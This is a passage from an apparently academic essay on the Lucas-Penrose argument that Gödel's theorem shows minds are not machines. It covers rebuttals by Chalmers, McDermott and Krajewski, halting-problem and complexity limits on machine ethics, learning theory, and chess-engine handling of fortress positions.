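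Penrose can reply that F stands for the ideal methods of mathematical proof, not for anyone's brain. But then the argument would show at most that the ideal is uncomputable, and people might still be computers that approximate it. Penrose acknowledges this possibility and asks how computers could access an uncomputable standard and use it to correct their errors.

A very simple program shows how. Given any other program, it first answers "never stops", then runs that program step by step and changes the answer to "stops" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always right. This does not solve the halting problem, because we usually cannot tell whether an answer of "never stops" is final. But the program approaches an uncomputable standard just by correcting its mistakes. The answers it never withdraws are exactly the truths about halting, which no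 formal system can list. Putnam made a related point in his review, which Krajewski quotes. To simulate mathematicians who change their minds about what they have proved, we would need a program that can also revise its conclusions, and such programs "are not of the kind to which Gödel's Theorem applies".

There may not be a single ideal either. Penrose once wrote that an error-free argument that convinces one mathematician will convince any other who fully grasps it. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, calls this false. From the Greeks to Gauss, almost all mathematicians rejected proofs that treat an infinite collection as a completed whole, and most now accept them. Penrose tries to avoid such disputes by considering only claims that a computation never halts, but he concedes that a mathematician's view of very large infinite sets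 may affect which of these claims she accepts.

Chalmers prefers not to rely on human error to answer Penrose. If error were the only flaw in Penrose's argument, no sound system could do all the arithmetic that people can, and we would need to be unsound to recognise that Gödel sentences are true. He finds this implausible. He therefore grants that people are fundamentally sound and asks whether they could be certain of it.

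### Why certainty of one's own consistency leads to contradiction

Chalmers adapted his answer from a suggestion by Daryl McCullough. It concerns a reasoner that can do basic arithmetic and make statements about its own beliefs. B(A) means that the reasoner believes A, and ⊢ A means that the reasoner can unassailably assert A. "False" stands for an absurdity such as 0 = 1. Lines 1 to 4 are assumptions about the reasoner, and the later lines follow from them.

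1. If ⊢ A, then ⊢ B(A). Whatever the reasoner can assert, it can also assert that it believes.
2. ⊢ (B(A) and B(A → C)) → B(C). It knows that it draws simple inferences: if it believes A, and believes that A implies C, then it believes C.
3. ⊢ B(A) → B(B(A)). It knows that when it believes something, it believes that it does.
4. ⊢ not B(false). It asserts that it is consistent.
5. ⊢ G ↔ not B(G). Using code numbers for sentences, as Gödel did, the reasoner constructs a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G".
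6. ⊢ B(G) → B(not B(G)). By line 5, G implies "not B(G)". By line 1, the reasoner asserts that it believes this implication. By line 2, if it believed G, it would believe "not B(G)".
7. ⊢ B(G) → B(B(G)). This is line 3 with G in place of A.
8. ⊢ B(G) → B(false). By lines 6 and 7, if the reasoner believed G, it would believe both "B(G)" and "not B(G)". By line 2, it would then believe an absurdity.
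9. ⊢ B(false) → B(G). An absurdity implies everything, including G, so by lines 1 and 2 a reasoner that believed one would believe G.
10. ⊢ G ↔ not B(false). By lines 8 and 9, the reasoner believes G exactly when it believes an absurdity, so we can replace "B(G)" in line 5 with "B(false)".
11. ⊢ B(G). The reasoner asserts "not B(false)" in line 4, so by line 10 it can assert G, and by line 1 it can assert that it believes G.
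12. ⊢ B(false). This follows from lines 8 and 11, and it contradicts line 4.

None of these lines refers to a program, so a mind that ran on uncomputable physics would contradict itself in the same way if it satisfied the four assumptions. Chalmers attributes the contradiction to line 4 and concludes that perhaps we are sound but "cannot know unassailably that we are sound". Another option is to reject one of the first three assumptions, since real people do not always know what they believe. Penrose would have difficulty doing so because, according to Chalmers, Penrose's own argument implicitly relies on them.

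The result is compatible with ordinary confidence in one's own reasoning, because a mathematician can trust her methods without being able to prove that they will never produce a contradiction. Krajewski also doubts that a formula of arithmetic captures what people usually mean by "I am consistent", since they partly mean that they intend to avoid contradictions.

### Penrose's restriction and the formal studies

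Penrose defends his argument by limiting it to P-sentences, the claims that a particular computation never halts. If the reasoner is not a computer, "I do not believe G" is not a claim about a computation, so G is not a P-sentence and the reasoner never has to decide whether it is true. Penrose compares this with set theory, where mathematicians can safely reason about sets of sets but run into paradox if they reason about the set of all sets.

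The restriction does not protect a computable reasoner in this way. "F never asserts G" is a P-sentence, because it means that a search through everything F asserts will never find G. By Gödel's second theorem, a computable reasoner that asserts the P-sentence expressing its own consistency is inconsistent, whereas Penrose's uncomputable reasoner can safely trust itself. This difference counts against mechanism only if human mathematicians can be certain that their own methods are sound.

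Krajewski shows that even with the restriction, Penrose still needs two premises to get a contradiction. The first is that people can in principle prove exactly the P-sentences that some system T proves. The second is that we know T is sound. Mechanists can accept the first and reject the second. If we know only that our own minds are sound, and not that we are T, the contradiction does not follow so simply.

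The supposition "I am F" was meant to supply the missing knowledge, because if I am F, F must be as sound as I am. But the mathematician's judgment is then "If I am F, this computation never halts", which is not a P-sentence because "I am F" is a claim about a person's methods of proof. Penrose's argument depends on our trusting such judgments too, so a guarantee that covers only P-sentences is not enough.

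Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that the Gödel argument requires "type-free" notions of truth and provability, meaning notions that also apply to sentences containing "true" and "provable". Unrestricted use of "true" produces paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", so Koellner constructs a system called DTK to handle these notions. Within it he proves Gödel's disjunction, the claim that either the mind surpasses every machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Krajewski reports that Koellner's exact counterparts of the arguments by Lucas and Penrose fail, including the "I am F" argument.

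*Penrose New Argument and Paradox* proves that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of Penrose's argument. It also describes a reasonable theory in which his general strategy leads to a sound argument against mechanism, but only by exploiting a pathological feature, which makes the argument implausible. Krajewski lists the logicians Per Lindström and Stewart Shapiro among the other critics of Penrose's argument. Someone could still find better principles about truth and provability, but these results show that Penrose needs such principles in addition to Gödel's theorem, and that the obvious candidates lead to paradox.

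One can reach this verdict without sympathy for artificial intelligence. Feferman thinks a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but says that Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen that view for him. He found a series of technical mistakes about logic in *Shadows of the Mind* and judged that correcting them would neither help nor hurt Penrose's case.

### Learning systems

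Penrose argued that if F underlies our mathematics, we could examine its axioms and rules one at a time and see that each was correct. Chalmers objects that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, or a network that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. By Craig's lemma, some set of axioms and rules yields the same results, but the rules may be as complicated as the network itself, in which case we could not tell by inspection that they were valid. That would not make our methods dubious, because a procedure can be reliable even if its user cannot analyse it.

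Penrose accepts that learning could produce something of "almost unimaginable complication", but he argues that the mechanisms behind it would still be knowable. Engineers who build a robot mathematician have to know its learning procedure, including any neural networks, simulated evolution, random inputs and artificial environment. He argues that they could use this knowledge to construct the formal system that corresponds to the robot's unassailable assertions, and then that system's Gödel sentence.

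*Shadows of the Mind* contains a dialogue in which a robot learns from its designer how people built it. The robot is certain that its unassailable assertions are never wrong, so it realises that the Gödel sentence of its own system must be true. But if the designer's account is correct, the robot cannot assert that sentence. It decides that God must have given it a divine algorithm through the random elements in its construction, and goes mad. McDermott suggests that the robot could instead calmly say that it must occasionally make mistakes, including its claim to be infallible.

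Penrose is right that a learning procedure and all its inputs together determine what it produces. Someone who knew both could in principle write down a Gödel sentence for the trained system. But the sentence is true only if the system is consistent, and knowing how engineers trained the system does not establish that it is. A language model's engineers have its training program and all its weights, yet they cannot prove that it will never contradict itself. Penrose therefore needs a way to derive a guarantee of soundness from a known training procedure, and he spends much of his third chapter trying to provide one.

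Random inputs are one obstacle to the Gödel argument, because if chance events cause a robot's mistakes, its output does not follow from its program alone. Penrose answers that the number of alternatives is finite, so one enormous computation could simulate every possible version of the robot. If mistakes are rare and independent, the answer most versions give will almost never be wrong. Gödel's theorem then applies to the whole ensemble, because it is itself a computation.

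McDermott objects that the simulation would have to include far more than robots. Mathematicians depend on colleagues, and some may have taken up the subject because of a beloved primary school teacher. The simulation might have to contain billions of copies of the universe, and it is unclear how anyone would find the mathematicians in it. Voting also removes only independent mistakes. A whole community missed Kempe's error, and robots that learned from the same examples could easily miss the same errors.

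A further difficulty is that a learner that receives information from the real world is not a closed system. Krajewski notes that if the information follows no computable pattern, the learner's output may not either, so there may be no formal system that corresponds to it. Arguments in Lucas's style have to exclude such inputs. Penrose replaces the real world with a simulated one, which he thinks would do as well. If he is wrong, his argument does not apply to reasoners that learn from the real world, as people do.

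His treatment of errors is more ingenious. In McDermott's restatement, a community of mathematicians decides whether particular programs halt. They get 500 years to answer each question and another 500 to check their answer for mistakes. Suppose that, if they get more time for longer questions, no mistake survives this check for any question up to a certain length. We can then build a program, Q*, that simulates the community, collects all the surviving answers up to that length, and derives their logical consequences. Everything Q* derives is true. By the usual diagonal argument, there is a computation involving Q* that never halts, but Q* cannot derive that it never halts.

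The question about this computation is also short enough to be among those the community considered, because the length limit appears in the program Q* only as a number. A limit of 1,000,000 characters adds only seven digits. So the community did not settle the question, because if it had, Q* would have collected the answer. McDermott accepts as a theorem that even a fallible reasoner, if it has a reliable way of filtering out its mistakes, leaves some question of limited length unanswered.

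The theorem does not show that people could answer the question. To answer it, they would have to know that the filter was reliable. Even if artificial intelligence succeeded completely and someone gave you the program of a computerised Gauss, you could not apply the construction to that program alone. The reliable reasoner in the theorem is a whole community together with its surroundings, so you would have to simulate all of that and then prove that no series of random inputs would ever lead it to overlook a mistake. McDermott conjectures that nobody could rule out such a mistake, either for the simulation or for the human community.

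At this stage Penrose considers only a finite number of assertions. For any finite list, some program removes exactly the errors, because a program can have the correct answers stored in it, but it is difficult to know which program that is. Penrose says that it would take a kind of conspiracy to prevent every computational procedure from weeding out the errors, but this difficulty arises without one.

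### Networks with exact real-valued weights

Krajewski observes that neural networks, genetic algorithms and machine learning leave the class of computable functions unchanged, but some idealised networks might be an exception. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that networks whose weights are ordinary fractions can do what a Turing machine can, and that networks whose weights are arbitrary real numbers can do more. If brains were networks of this second kind, human thought could be uncomputable even if every argument from Gödel's theorem failed.

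The extra power comes from the infinitely many digits of a real number. If all programs are listed in order, there is a number *w* between 0 and 1 whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program halts and 0 if it does not. A network with *w* as a weight can read the digits one by one. It doubles the number and checks whether the result is at least 1. If so, the digit is 1, and the network subtracts 1 before continuing; otherwise the digit is 0. The network can therefore determine whether any program halts, because *w* already contains all the answers.

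Each doubling also doubles any error in the stored value. If *w* is wrong by one part in a trillion, the error is as large as the signal after about 40 doublings, and any digits read after that are meaningless. Physical components, including nerve cells, always add some noise at each step, which makes the error worse, so no physical network could reliably read more than a limited number of digits. A Turing machine could store those digits in a table. It is also hard to see how *w* could get into a brain, since finite experience can fix only finitely many of its digits. Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem is correct, but it gives no reason to think that brains or learning machines can do anything uncomputable.

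### The version that survives

According to Krajewski, Gödel's theorem implies that our minds cannot be equivalent to a consistent machine if we can also prove the Gödel sentence that expresses the machine's consistency. Penrose's more modest conclusion, that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm, holds for the same reason. McDermott calls this conclusion "correct but harmless to AI research" because it allows for algorithms that are as good as human mathematicians and just as fallible.

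Gödel's own disjunction claims more, and most participants in the debate accept it. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), a companion to Koellner's paper, defines the claim that the mind is not a machine to mean that the mathematical outputs of the idealised human mind differ from those of any idealised finite machine. Avron objects that "the idealised human mind" is not a mathematical notion, and that no theorem can establish that everything people could prove forms a definite collection. If he is right, even the disjunction depends on a philosophical assumption. The idealisation is harder still to defend for moral judgment, because people's moral convictions often conflict and nobody has described ideal methods that would remove the conflicts.

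## Proofs that some moral questions defeat any algorithm

Lucas and Penrose had to assume a good deal about human reasoning to show that minds surpass machines. Some writers on machine ethics avoid this by making claims only about machines. They describe moral choices in which the right answer depends on what a program will do, and they use the halting problem to argue that no algorithm can always find that answer. Results about computing time apply to more moral questions, because an algorithm that could answer a question in principle might need millions of years to do it.

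### The robot and the programmer

Englert and colleagues start from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. In some versions, nobody could know how to choose well. For example, you might shoot a villain to stop her diverting the trolley onto some workers, without knowing that the switch has rusted in place. To show a limit on algorithms in particular, they needed a case in which one option is clearly better and a robot has all the information that determines which.

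In their case, the villain says she has reformed and has built an automatic control for the repaired switch. She delivers it in person, with its source code. If any signal could make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, a robot guard should keep her in custody. Otherwise, the robot should release her and let her install the software. She also promises that the software always responds in time proportional to the signal's length. This seems to make the robot's job easier, because software that always responds cannot get stuck in an endless loop.

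The robot still cannot judge every case correctly. The proof turns any question about halting into a question about switch software:

1. Take any program B and any input *y* for it.
2. Write switch software that contains both. When it receives a signal of *n* symbols, it runs B on *y* for *n* steps.
3. If B stops within those *n* steps, the software sends the train onto the closed track. Otherwise it sends the train somewhere safe.

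This software always responds and, if programmed carefully, does so within the promised time. A long enough signal will make it crash if B eventually stops, but no signal will if B runs for ever. A robot that judged all such software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Suppose B searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The software is dangerous if the conjecture is false and harmless if it is true. To know whether to release the programmer, the robot would have to settle the conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to do since 1742.

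The robot can try longer and longer signals. If the software is dangerous, the robot will eventually find a signal that causes a crash, but if the software is harmless, no number of tests will prove it. A robot that waits for certainty will therefore never release a guilty programmer, but it may hold an innocent one for ever.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that no robot can judge all possible software correctly, although for any one piece of software, some robot gives the right verdict. A programmer who knows how a robot works can write software that it misjudges. Her software contains a copy of the robot's program and a copy of its own text. When it receives *n* symbols, it runs the robot's program for *n* steps to see whether the robot would judge this same software safe. If the robot's verdict is "release", the software sends the train onto the closed track. Otherwise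 it behaves safely. If the robot releases her, it is wrong because a long enough signal will cause a crash. If it detains her, it is wrong because no signal will cause one. Another robot might judge this software correctly, but she could write different software that it would misjudge. Lucas's argument against the mechanist works the same way, and it also requires him to know which machine he is arguing about.

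Real switches receive signals of limited length. Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so only a signal of more than a billion billion symbols could make the Goldbach software cause a crash. At a million symbols a second, that signal would take over 30,000 years to arrive, so the robot can release the programmer without settling the conjecture. A limit on signal length makes all the other cases decidable too, but trying every possibility may take far too long, as it may with a limit on memory.

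A wrong verdict might not be a moral failure. A judge who acquits a guilty defendant because the evidence is weak may have judged well, and we would not expect her to settle Goldbach's conjecture first. Englert and colleagues count any mistake about the software as a moral one. They also allow the robot only two options, although a sensible guard might release the programmer and refuse to install her software.

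The proof gives no reason to think that a human guard would do better. Like the robot, he could read the code and test it, but he would have no special insight into Goldbach's conjecture. Englert and colleagues leave open how often a robot would fail in practice. Even "most programs" is hard to define when there are infinitely many, because the proportion that a test judges correctly can depend on how people encode programs as text.

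They worry that armies will use the theorem as an excuse and call a wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon provably unavoidable. The theorem would not support this excuse, because it implies only that each robot is wrong in at least one of infinitely many cases, not that a particular robot had to be wrong in a particular case.

### The drone that might never decide

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses the halting problem to argue against learned systems. He imagines a military drone that has inferred three commitments from examples of human conduct: to destroy military targets, especially aircraft, to minimise collateral damage, and to respect international law. Before the drone acts, its program has to determine whether the action is morally acceptable and consistent with all three. The drone approves a strike on an airbase, but civilians then gather next to the target,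 apparently as human shields, and it has to decide again. It continues the approved strike while it calculates. If the calculation never ends, the drone will hit the base without having decided whether the strike is still acceptable.

To rule this out, we would want a "Moral Checking Machine" to determine beforehand whether the drone will always reach a decision. Passamonti argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible. He holds that a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in the time available. Nobody can guarantee that the drone will do so, so he concludes that it is not a moral agent. He writes that a human operator "would always decide on a new action".

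The halting theorem excludes a checker that works for every program, but the army only needs one that works for this drone. If the drone runs on a standard neural network, checking is easy. The network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it does the same number of multiplications whatever its weights are. An engineer can therefore prove that the network will produce an answer, and calculate how long it will take, without interpreting the weights. A language model produces its text piece by piece and might go on indefinitely, but its designers can set a maximum length. Passamonti limits his conclusion to learned systems because nobody can read what they have learned. That is irrelevant to whether they will stop, and many of them are easier to check than an explicit-rule program with many loops.

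Even if nobody can prove that a program will stop, a timer can interrupt it. The drone's engineers could program it to break off the attack if it has not reached a decision within two seconds. Many trains have a similar device, which applies the brakes if the driver stops responding. Passamonti's drone strikes by default because he describes it that way, not because Turing's theory requires it.

Passamonti also gives no evidence for the claim about human operators. People sometimes freeze in an emergency, and if a single failure to decide disqualified someone as a moral agent, few people would qualify. Reaching a decision is also a very low standard, since a drone that always struck its target would meet it.

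### Rice's theorem and programs built to be checked

We usually want to know more about a moral machine than whether it will answer. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that the limit on testing covers nearly everything about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can tell correctly for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines.

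Suppose an algorithm T could determine, for any program, whether it ever advises a doctor to lie to a patient. Take any program B and input *y*, and write a new program that first runs B on *y*, ignores the result, and then answers every question with "Lie to the patient". The new program advises lying if B stops on *y*, and otherwise gives no advice. Applying T to the new program would therefore show whether B stops on *y*. No algorithm can do this for every program and input, so T cannot exist.

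Engineers can still write particular programs and prove how they behave. Suppose a neural network in a hospital robot proposes doses of a drug, and a last step, written by hand, replaces any dose above 50 milligrams with a call to a nurse. If every dose has to pass through this step, we can prove that the program never orders more than 50 milligrams at once, without knowing anything about the network. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a much larger, computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires.

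Englert and colleagues recommend making such proofs compulsory for intelligent machines. The producer would have to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. This would also help the robot guard, which could refuse to install any software whose programmer didn't provide a proof. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it is safe, but checking a finished proof is routine. The guard would sometimes reject harmless software, but it would never install dangerous software if the specification was right.

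However, to verify a program, someone must first write an exact specification, such as "no dose above 50 milligrams." "No cruel remarks" is too vague, and if McDowell is right about moral codes, nobody could make it exact without getting some cases wrong. In ethics this may be a greater obstacle than Rice's theorem, because it affects even programs that engineers design to be verified.

### The cost of a right answer

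Suppose a relief coordinator has to plan twelve steps after an earthquake and has ten options at each. There are 10¹² possible plans. A computer that assesses a million plans a second would need about eleven and a half days to assess them all. With twenty steps, it would need more than three million years. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only three more steps in the same time.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Nobody has found such a method for any of a large family of problems known as NP-hard. A fast method for any of them would give fast methods for thousands of other problems, and people have been looking for those for decades. Most experts therefore believe that no fast method exists, although nobody has proved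 it.

Consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, leads to problems of this kind even if we know how good every outcome would be. Choosing the best of *n* single actions takes only *n* assessments. But actions can help or hinder one another, so in general an agent has to assess combinations of actions, and there are 2ⁿ combinations of *n* actions. If the order matters too, the number grows even faster.

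Predicting the consequences is also hard. A Bayesian network is a diagram that records how the probability of each event depends on others, such as how rain affects the risk of a landslide and how a landslide affects the roads. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating them is NP-hard too. Omid Madani and colleagues showed that finding the best policy can even be undecidable if an agent cannot fully observe its situation and has to consider consequences with no time limit.

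Checking whether a plan violates a duty seems to take less computation than checking whether it brings about the best outcome. In 2020 Felix Lindner and colleagues compared how much computation it takes to check whether a plan is permissible under different moral principles. If the principle is a list of forbidden actions, a program only has to compare each action in the plan with the list once. If the principle is to bring about the best outcome, the program has to find out whether another plan would have done better, which is at least as hard as any NP-hard problem it could face in checking for harm. A principle against causing harm falls between the two, because several actions together may cause the harm.

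Checking an action against the list of forbidden actions is quick only if someone has already classified the action, which is the difficult part. A program can look up "lying" in a moment, but it first has to identify a tactful remark to a frightened patient as a lie. Some duties also require an agent to consider what everyone else will do. Suppose we should all follow the set of policies that would be best for everyone, chosen from the sets in which nobody could gain by changing their own policy alone. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that finding such a set is NP-hard, even with only two people.

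Checking a machine can take as much computation as making its decisions. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying simple, exactly stated properties of a common type of neural network is NP-hard. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues more generally that complexity is a barrier to learning and checking aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that fits what people want. Such arguments need evidence that engineers will meet the hard cases, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a problem that is intractable in general may be easy in most of the cases people need to solve.

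### Shortcuts for machines and people

The relief coordinator does not need to assess a trillion plans if, at each step, only the present situation matters and not how it came about. Suppose there are 1,000 possible situations. The computer can find the best option for each situation at the last step, use those results to find the best options at the step before, and work back to the start. It compares ten options in 1,000 situations at each of twelve steps, for a total of 120,000 assessments. At a million a second, this takes about an eighth of a second, and the resulting plan is still the best one.

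Where no such shortcut exists, an agent may have to accept less than the best. Suppose a charity can open clinics at ten of 100 possible sites and wants as many people as possible to live within an hour's walk of one. The ten sites can be chosen in about 17 trillion ways. A simple rule of thumb is to choose the site that serves the most people, then the site that serves the most people not yet served, and so on. This takes only 955 assessments. George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that methods of this kind always achieve at least 63 per cent of the best possible result, and they usually do much better. Whether 63 per cent would be good enough is a separate, moral question. Other problems, including calculating probabilities in Bayesian networks, allow no such guarantee in general if, as experts believe, no fast algorithm can solve NP-hard problems.

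People depend on shortcuts too. A human coordinator could not consider a trillion plans in a lifetime. If morality required the best plan, she and a machine would both usually fail. Both may succeed if it requires only a reasonable plan that she could find in time.

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes a trade-off between moral breadth and moral depth for any agent with limited resources. In the paper, breadth is the number of individuals or groups the agent considers separately, plus the number of connections between them. Depth is how many steps ahead the agent traces the consequences. Both take time and memory. The coordinator could treat each district as a single unit and look several weeks ahead, or consider every household and look no further than tomorrow. Two people with the same values may therefore disagree because one considered more people and the other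 looked further ahead.

Kanwal and colleagues say they do not argue for any ethical theory, and they regard the familiar theories as strategies that save effort in different conditions. But they measure each strategy by how far it falls short of an ideal agent that maximises welfare over time. Someone who thinks a promise matters apart from its effects on welfare would reject this standard. The paper's point about limited resources does not depend on the standard, because working out what one has promised and to whom also takes time.

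Limits can even make agents behave better. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. Suppose they know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In the last round, they have no future cooperation to lose, so perfectly rational players will cheat. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and by the same reasoning they will cheat in every earlier round. Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that players whose memories are too small to count the rounds can cooperate, and that neither will gain by changing strategy.

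### Learning to judge as people do

Virtue ethics puts character and experience at the centre of morality, so it raises the question of how hard it is to learn good judgment from examples. Part of the answer comes from a theory of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose that some rule among *H* candidates gives the right verdict in every case, and that a machine finds a rule that agrees with all its examples. Its rule will then have an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least

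(1/ε) × ln(*H*/δ).

If every candidate rule can be written in 1,000 binary digits, *H* is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Even with that many rules, about 14,000 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure that the machine will be wrong in at most 5 per cent of new cases. But the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples, and Graff doubts this because society keeps changing.

The machine also has to find a rule that fits the examples, and this may be intractable even when there are plenty of them. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that it is NP-hard for some very simple kinds of rule, such as "an act is wrong if it is deceptive and harmful, or coercive and selfish". The task becomes tractable if the machine may state the rule in a different form. The rule above is equivalent to saying that an act is wrong if it meets four conditions: it is deceptive or coercive, deceptive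 or selfish, harmful or coercive, and harmful or selfish. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are only about 20,000 possible conditions of this kind, so the machine can start with all of them and delete each one that a known wrong act fails to meet. A proof that learning is intractable may therefore apply only to learners that must state their rules in a particular form.

In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a much more general result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem. They concluded from it that machine learning from examples cannot produce human-like artificial intelligence. Guerzhoy restates the theorem in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). A learner can take samples of human behaviour, each recording a situation and what a person did in it. From these it must produce a program, within a given length limit, that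 chooses a suitable behaviour in new situations slightly more often than chance. If 20 of 100 possible behaviours would be suitable, a random choice succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and the program has to do only a little better. The learner is also allowed to fail sometimes to find such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless argue that the task is intractable, because a fast method for it would also solve a problem that computer scientists know to be intractable.

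Guerzhoy objects to what the proof assumes about the distribution of the data (how often each combination of situation and behaviour occurs). Learning to cope with every possible distribution would indeed be intractable. For example, if some creatures' response to each situation depended on a secret code that no one could break in a reasonable time, a machine could watch them for centuries without learning to predict them. But human behaviour might be nothing like this, and the theorem gives no reason to think it is. To repair the proof, someone would have to say what distinguishes human behaviour from arbitrary data and then prove that learning human behaviour is still intractable.

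Language models also provide evidence that much human behaviour is not among the hard cases, because they have learned from examples to predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Defenders of the theorem can reply that it concerns how the resources needed for learning grow as situations become longer and more complicated, so success at today's scale does not refute it. That reply is mathematically correct, but it also makes the theorem less useful for predicting what a machine of any particular size can learn.

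Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, because human beings and the processes that show intelligence are complex systems whose behaviour we cannot capture in a model. They emphasise "non-ergodic" environments, in which even a very long record of events may not show how often things will happen in future. Mechanists often reply, correctly, that a large enough neural network can approximate any function in a very broad class, but training may not find the right network, and past data may not contain enough information to find it.

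Unpredictable environments are a problem for human judges too, because people also learn from a limited past and have to act in a future that may be different. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need to show that people have some way of coping that a machine could not have. A machine might also match a nurse's verdicts without modelling everything else about her, just as she can judge what a patient needs without being able to predict the rest of his life. Landgrebe and Smith are not persuaded by machines' rapidly rising test scores, partly because some of the test questions may have been in the training data.

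## What machine performance in mathematics and puzzles shows

Penrose thinks the difference between people and computers should show in what they do, so machine performance is evidence for or against his view. In his 1996 reply, he predicted that a computer without genuine understanding would in most cases "eventually be found out, when subjected to sensitive enough questioning". He also did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" he had written for the robot mathematician in *Shadows of the Mind*. Language models now hold conversations of that kind, including about Gödel's theorem, so he was wrong about dialogue. His prediction about questioning is harder to assess because he set no time limit. One of his examples of a question that exposes a machine comes from chess.

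### The chess position that Deep Thought misplayed

In a chess position from *Shadows of the Mind*, White has only a king and eight pawns against Black's king, eight pawns, two rooks and a bishop. In a diagram from a 1995 online discussion, White's king is on b2 and the white pawns are on a3, b4, c5, d4, e3, f4, g5 and h6. Black's king is on g8, the rooks are on a5 and h8, the bishop is on f7, and the black pawns are on a4, b5, c6, d5, e4, f5, g6 and h7. White is to move and can capture the rook on a5 with the pawn on b4. The computer Deep Thought, a predecessor of IBM's Deep Blue, took the rook and lost.

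Hartston (1996), in *Chess / Deep Blue seizure*, explains what any thinking human would notice. Each white pawn stands directly in front of a black one, so no pawn can advance, and together they form a wall across the whole board. Black's rooks and bishop can never get out from behind it. The bishop cannot attack the wall because it moves only on light squares and all the white pawns are on dark ones. White can draw by moving the king back and forth for the rest of the game. Chess players call a defence that cannot be broken a fortress. If White takes the rook instead, a pawn leaves the wall and Black eventually breaks through the gap.

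Deep Thought went wrong here because it looked some moves ahead and counted pieces. If White takes the rook, White is one rook behind instead of two, and the breakthrough comes too late for the search to find it. The draw is also hard to find by search because it depends on something never happening. The rules end a game after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but a program cannot examine every line of play that far ahead. A person does not need to, because she thinks about the wall instead of the moves.

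A program can check for a wall too. In *Computer Judgment*, the discussion that contains the diagram, Whittington (1995) estimated that writing code for such positions would take about two days. Another contributor, Walter Ravenek, replied that his program Arthur already had code that looked for an unbroken chain of pawns that the stronger side could not capture. He had switched it off because such positions hardly ever occur and the check slowed the program down. A third contributor left an ordinary chess program running on a slow home computer, and after about 80 minutes it chose the king move and scored the position as almost exactly level. These reports are informal, but they suggest that other programs did not have to share the weakness that the position exposed in Deep Thought.

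Hartston thought generalisation was a harder problem. If we replace the white pawn on b4 with a white bishop, a person who understood the first position will see that the bishop must not take the rook either. A program with a rule about blocked pawns may miss this. Hartston wrote that machines had no way to learn from examples.

### How later engines handle fortresses

In 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published another position, in which White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and several pawns. Black can move only the bishops, and all three are on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. Frederic Friedel reports in ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) that the engine Fritz 13 scored Black as ahead by the equivalent of almost 32 pawns. He also points out that this error hardly matters,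 because an engine playing White will hold the draw anyway. In Deep Thought's position, White loses if the engine misjudges the fortress.

According to Futility Closet (2020), a follow-up to the puzzle maintained that programs do not "understand" the position even though they play it correctly. The lack of understanding was clearer in some programs on a low skill setting, which, playing Black, refused to repeat moves, gave up their bishops one after another and eventually lost. Yet this understanding is easy to program. A contributor to *Penrose Puzzle*, a discussion among engine programmers, explained that a simple check of which piece blocks which reduces the game to three bishops against a king. A computer can then work out every possible continuation in about a tenth of a second.

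*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested whether engines could classify 53 positions as wins, draws or losses. The positions included this one, variations on it and other fortresses. Stockfish 15, one of the strongest engines at the time, was right on 57 per cent with 20 minutes a move and 42 per cent with two minutes. A quickly trained version of AlphaZero, a neural-network program that learns chess by playing against itself, was right on fewer than 4 per cent. AlphaZero's score rose to 96 per cent when it started half its practice games from puzzle positions, without being given the solutions.

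This was partly because AlphaZero had practised on the same positions it was tested on. When the researchers held back 17 positions but let it practise on similar ones, it solved 88 per cent of the 17. When they held back the 2017 position and all its variations, it solved only 12 per cent of them. So AlphaZero could learn from examples, as Hartston had hoped machines would, but what it learned from one kind of fortress helped little with another. People seem to be much better at applying what they learn to new kinds of position. Zahavy and colleagues regard AlphaZero's difficulty as a familiar problem of generalisation and exploration, and they stress that the puzzles are computable, as they must be in a finite game.

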